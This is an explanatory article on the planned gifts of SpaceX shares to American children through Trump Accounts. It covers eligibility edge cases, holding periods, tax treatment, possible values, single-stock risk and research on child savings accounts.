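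### Hard cases

#### A baby born in January 2027

This baby will have no account in December, so it will not receive the company's share if SpaceX delivers on time. Musk's share is harder to predict. According to the release, he will match the number of shares SpaceX gives, which suggests that he will give to the same accounts. But he has promised a share to every child in America, which will include this baby by June.

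The donors have not said whether the roughly 1.8 million children who will be born between mid-December and mid-June will receive shares. The Treasury's rules would not exclude them, since parents can open an account once a child has a Social Security number, which usually takes a few weeks.

#### A 17-year-old who turns 18 before June

A teenager born in March 2009 can have an account in 2026 and receive the company's share in December, but Musk's share will probably come too late. Because the teenager turned 17 in 2026, the account's growth period and the special rules on contributions end on 31 December. The account then follows the ordinary rules for retirement accounts, which have no provision for a charity to give stock to millions of people.

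A teenager born in December 2009 has the same problem, despite still being 17 when Musk's lock-up ends. All of the about 4 million Americans born in 2009 could miss his share, and they could also miss the company's if SpaceX does not deliver it until January. The published rules nearly settle this case, but neither donor has mentioned it. Musk could still give these teenagers a share outside the accounts.

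#### A child without a Social Security number

Under the rules, this child cannot have a Trump Account and so cannot receive either share through one. Musk's October promise of a share for every kid would have covered the child, but nobody has announced another way to deliver that share.

A child who later gets a qualifying number can have an account until the end of the year they turn 17. They could then receive future gifts, such as Musk's promised yearly share, but there is no provision for making up a missed share.

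#### A family that opted out

Before October a family could stay out of the programme by not applying. A survey that Almazora links to found that more than a quarter of mothers planned to opt out. Since automatic enrolment began, a child whose family does nothing gets an unclaimed account, and Almazora's description of the September rules includes no way to refuse one.

A child whose parents choose not to claim the account is in the same position as any other child with an unclaimed account. If SpaceX includes unclaimed accounts, the child will receive the share even if the parents don't want it. If it excludes them, the child will miss out unless a parent claims the account before SpaceX does its count.

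## What a child can do with the shares

A child who receives a SpaceX share will own it immediately, but the family may be unable to sell it for up to five years under the Treasury's September regulations. Section 530A also normally prohibits withdrawing the share or its value from the Trump Account until the year the child turns 18.

### The holding period

Lin reports that donated stock must generally stay in the account for five years or until the growth period ends, whichever comes first. The growth period ends on 31 December of the year the child turns 17.

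The table applies the rule to three children, assuming that SpaceX delivers its share in December 2026 and Musk delivers his in June 2027.

| Child in December 2026 | Family can sell company share from | Family can sell Musk's share from | Child can withdraw money from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn (born 2026) | December 2031 | June 2032 | 1 January 2044 |
| 10-year-old (born 2016) | December 2031 | June 2032 | 1 January 2034 |
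| 16-year-old (born 2010) | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

Older children wait much less. A 17-year-old who gets the company's share in mid-December 2026 could sell it about two weeks later, while a 12-year-old sibling would have to wait the full five years.

Each share has its own holding period. If Musk gives another share every year, a young child will usually have about five that the family cannot yet sell.

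Almazora reports that a trustee can sell early after certain corporate transactions or if a national exchange delists the stock, but not because the company's finances have deteriorated. If SpaceX lost most of its value but stayed on the Nasdaq, the trustee would still have to hold the shares. A trustee that sells before the rules allow must buy back the same number and class of shares, which could be expensive if the price has risen.

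Jane Ditelberg of Northern Trust told CNBC that the holding period also protects donors from a wave of selling that could lower the share price. But it mostly postpones that selling, because if all accounts qualify, more than 40 million children will become free to sell their shares at once in December 2031. Together, though, they would hold only about a third of one percent of SpaceX's stock.

#### After the holding period

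The rule sets a minimum holding period for the stock, and neither Almazora nor Lin describes a duty to sell when it ends. Under the Treasury's argument that a donated share is not an investment of account funds, the share could also stay in the account.

The proceeds of a sale are account funds, however, so during the growth period they must go into an approved index fund and could not be used to buy SpaceX stock back. The parents of a newborn would have about 12 years, from December 2031 to the end of 2043, to decide whether to sell. They would owe no tax on the sale because it would happen inside a retirement account.

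The index-fund rule stops applying when the growth period ends, according to the IRS. The young adult can then keep the SpaceX share, buy more, or sell it and choose other investments.

### Votes, dividends and changes at SpaceX

It is unclear who would vote a child's shares. In an ordinary IRA, the trustee or custodian holds the stock and usually passes voting materials to the account's owner, but a minor would need an adult to act on their behalf.

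The Treasury's March proposal, published alongside the IRS's *Trump Accounts Contribution Pilot Program* (2026), would let the responsible adult choose among eligible investments, move the account to another firm or name a successor. It does not list voting shares among the adult's powers, perhaps because the Treasury wrote it six months before allowing donated stock.

The Treasury makes the decisions for unclaimed accounts, so if its powers included voting, it could control tens of millions of votes in a company that sells rocket launches to the government. The trustee could avoid this by not voting those shares. Musk controls most of the votes, so the outcome would be the same either way.

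SpaceX is losing money and investing heavily, so it is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. If it did, the trustee would collect the money for the account, and the family could not spend it. During the growth period, the dividend would presumably have to go into an index fund, like any other cash in the account.

If SpaceX split its stock, any extra shares a child received would presumably be subject to the original shares' holding period, since otherwise families could sell them early.

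A merger could end the child's ownership of SpaceX. If a buyer paid cash, the trustee would have to put the money into an index fund. If the buyer paid in its own stock, the child could end up with shares in a company that never made a gift, and it is unclear whether the rest of the holding period would apply to those shares. The abandoned Tesla deal would not have raised this problem, because the children would have kept their SpaceX shares.

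In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid only after all creditors and usually get nothing. The exception for delisted stock would help little, since an exchange normally removes a bankrupt company's shares after they have lost most of their value. The child would not owe SpaceX's debts but could not deduct the loss from other income.

### Withdrawals and tax

The ban on early withdrawals applies even in hardship. The law makes a few exceptions, such as moving the balance to another Trump Account or, in the year a disabled child turns 17, to an ABLE account, a savings account for people with disabilities.

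Once the ordinary IRA rules apply, the young adult can keep the money in the account, withdraw cash, or move the SpaceX share itself to a regular brokerage account. Current law doesn't require withdrawals until age 75.

#### Why the whole value is taxable

Parents contribute after-tax money, so their child can later withdraw that amount, which tax lawyers call the account's basis, tax-free. Section 530A does not count the government's $1,000 deposit, untaxed employer contributions, or gifts from charities and governments toward basis.

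Donated stock belongs to the last group, so its basis is zero. The child will owe ordinary income tax on the share's full value when it leaves the account, including the roughly $127 it was worth when it entered. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of Notice 2025-68* (2025) explains that trustees must report the source and amount of each contribution so that the taxable amount can be calculated.

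A child whose account also holds money from parents cannot withdraw the tax-free part first. Each withdrawal contains some of both:

taxable part = withdrawal × (1 − basis ÷ account value)

Suppose the parents contribute $1,000, the two SpaceX shares are worth $255, and neither amount has grown. The account is worth $1,255, and if the child withdraws $255, about $52 of it is taxable. The remaining $203 of the gift's value is taxed later.

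#### The early-withdrawal penalty

Anyone who withdraws from a traditional IRA before the age of 59½ generally owes an extra 10% on the taxable part. The exceptions most relevant to a young adult are:

- college costs, including tuition and books
- up to $10,000 over a lifetime for a first home
- up to $5,000 after the birth or adoption of a child
- up to $1,000 in a year for a personal emergency, with limits on how soon the owner can do this again
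- disability, or medical bills above 7.5% of income

These exceptions remove the penalty but not the income tax. The emergency exception alone would cover both SpaceX shares at any price up to $500 each.

Many students would owe no income tax on so small a sum. In 2026 a person claimed as a dependent can receive at least $1,350 before owing federal income tax. A student with no other income who withdrew $255 would owe at most the 10% penalty, about $26. That student could instead move the money to a Roth IRA, an account that pays out tax-free in retirement, and owe neither tax nor penalty.

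#### Other routes and state taxes

Shortly after the October pledge, Rios (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk Wants to Give Every Kid in America a SpaceX Share* that a child's tax would depend on how Musk delivered the gift. If he had put a share in a custodial account, the child would have taken over his tax basis, which is probably close to zero. Almost the whole value would have been taxable on sale as a long-term capital gain, at a federal rate of 0% on low incomes and 15% on most others. In a Trump Account, the rates run from 10% to 37%, but the child can postpone the tax for decades.

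Western CPE suggests that many families use several types of account. It recommends 529 plans (state-sponsored education savings accounts) for college because withdrawals for education are tax-free. It describes the Trump Account as the one that "collects the free money".

States may tax the accounts differently from the federal government, and California is the large state most likely to do so. Its tax law generally follows the federal code as it stood on 1 January 2025, six months before Congress created Trump Accounts. Unless California adopts the newer rules, it could tax income inside the account each year. A SpaceX share that pays no dividend would produce no such income until the trustee sold it. Texas and Florida have no personal income tax.

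### What two shares could be worth

The table starts with two shares worth $255 on the day they arrive. The amounts are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column is for a child who withdraws everything after 18 years, pays 12% income tax and qualifies for no exception to the 10% penalty.

| Illustration | After 5 years | After 18 years | Left after tax and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 7% a year | $358 | $862 | $672 |
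| No growth | $255 | $255 | $199 |
| A 50% fall with no recovery | $128 | $128 | $99 |

With inflation of 2.5% a year, $862 in 18 years would buy about what $550 buys today.

The official TrumpAccounts.gov calculator projects much faster growth. Tronco reports that the calculator turns $1,000 into $243,000 by age 55, which requires returns of more than 10% a year. At the same rate, $255 would grow to about $62,000. At the 7% that financial planners assumed in interviews with Fortune, it would grow to about $10,500.

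Both rates are assumed returns on a broad stock market investment, and a single company's shares can do far better or worse. For SpaceX's share price to grow by 7% a year for 18 years, the company would have to be worth about $5.8 trillion at the end, even if it issued no more stock.

### The case against a single stock

The main concern is that many accounts would depend heavily on one company. The two shares would make up about 20% of a newborn's account even with the government's $1,000 deposit, and many other children's accounts would hold only the shares.

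A 2018 study by the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder supports this concern. It covered nearly 26,000 US stocks that traded between 1926 and 2016. Only 42.6% of them earned more over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, which are among the safest investments. The best-performing 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills. A child with one stock probably owns none of those companies, while an index fund is sure to own most of them.

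Large falls are also common. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan found in 2014 that since 1980 about 40% of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, had fallen at least 70% from their peak and never substantially recovered.

Shares in newly listed companies have a poor record. The economist Jay Ritter followed 1,526 companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. Their shares returned an average of 34% over the next three years, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed.

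These studies probably overstate the danger for SpaceX, because they count every company equally and most listed companies are small. SpaceX is one of the world's largest companies and was 24 years old when it went public. Its size makes a total loss in the next few years less likely and another hundredfold gain nearly impossible.

A free share cannot leave a child poorer, so the cost of holding a single stock is what the same money might have earned in an index fund. The holding period imposes that cost by preventing families from switching. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told CNBC that he favours giving families more choice of investments, but that here "you have no choice in the asset" and cannot sell it for five years. Letting families sell immediately would meet most of his objection, though donors might then be less willing to give stock.

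The other common criticism is that the gift is too small to matter. In-state tuition at a public university averages nearly $12,000 a year. Even after 18 years of 7% growth, the two shares would pay for about 7% of one year's tuition at today's rates.

### The case for ownership

Supporters expect the shares to change how families behave. Owning part of a famous company may make a child curious about business and investing, and a parent who claims the account to manage the share may start saving. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a critic of Trump, also urged parents after the pledge to consider the accounts despite political disagreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Critic Jared Polis Urges Parents To Put Politics Aside* (2026).

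Regular saving would soon matter more than the gift. A family that added $10 a month for 18 years and earned 7% a year would have about $4,100, almost five times what the two shares would be worth at the same rate. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that relatives and friends have already contributed more than $1 billion, but that is only around $100 for each claimed account. The average probably reflects a minority of families who give a lot and a majority who give nothing.

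#### The Oklahoma experiment

The best evidence on whether a free deposit leads families to save comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids, an experiment that Michael Sherraden and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis began in 2007. They drew a random sample of babies from the state's birth records, recruited 2,704 families, and randomly assigned 1,358 to a treatment group and 1,346 to a control group.

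Each baby in the treatment group automatically got an account in Oklahoma's 529 plan with $1,000 in it. For a limited time, their parents could get a $100 bonus for opening an account of their own, and poorer families could have some of their savings matched. The control group got none of this, although any family in Oklahoma could open a 529 account.

Automatic enrolment worked almost perfectly, but families saved little. In the first few years, about one in six families in the treatment group opened their own account, compared with a few in a hundred in the control group. Fewer than one in ten treatment families deposited any of their own money.

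When the children were about four, mothers in the treatment group reported slightly better social and emotional development in their children, and the difference was larger in disadvantaged families. The researchers also found that the accounts helped mothers keep high hopes for their children's education. These results rest mainly on mothers' interview answers, and the early studies could not show whether more of the children would go to college.

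The Oklahoma experiment offers only modest support for the SpaceX gift. Its deposit was about four times as large, went into diversified funds and came with information and incentives to save. If most parents added nothing under those conditions, the surge in claimed Trump Accounts since November may not lead to much saving.

#### Small sums and real stocks

Some researchers argue that even tiny accounts matter because they make children think of themselves as future students. William Elliott and colleagues found in 2013 that children from low- and moderate-income families with less than $500 saved for school were about three times as likely to enrol in college as those with no account. The study was not an experiment, and parents who save for college probably encourage it in other ways too, so the money may explain only a little of the difference.

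Britain tried small deposits on a national scale. Its Child Trust Fund gave most children born between September 2002 and January 2011 at least £250, with more for poorer families, in an account they could withdraw from at 18. In 2024 the British tax authority said that about 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, worth £2,200 on average. Many probably did not know the accounts existed and so learned little from them.

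Owning stock can change adults' attitudes. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave a random subset of 1,345 voters $50 to $100 of Israeli or Palestinian stocks. The recipients became roughly four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured a peace settlement. Jha and Shayo later found that the experience also improved participants' financial knowledge and confidence, especially among women.

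The Israeli portfolios were worth less than two SpaceX shares, so a small gift can have a measurable effect. But the participants were adults who made trading decisions every week, while most American children and their parents will have nothing to decide about their SpaceX stock until December 2031.
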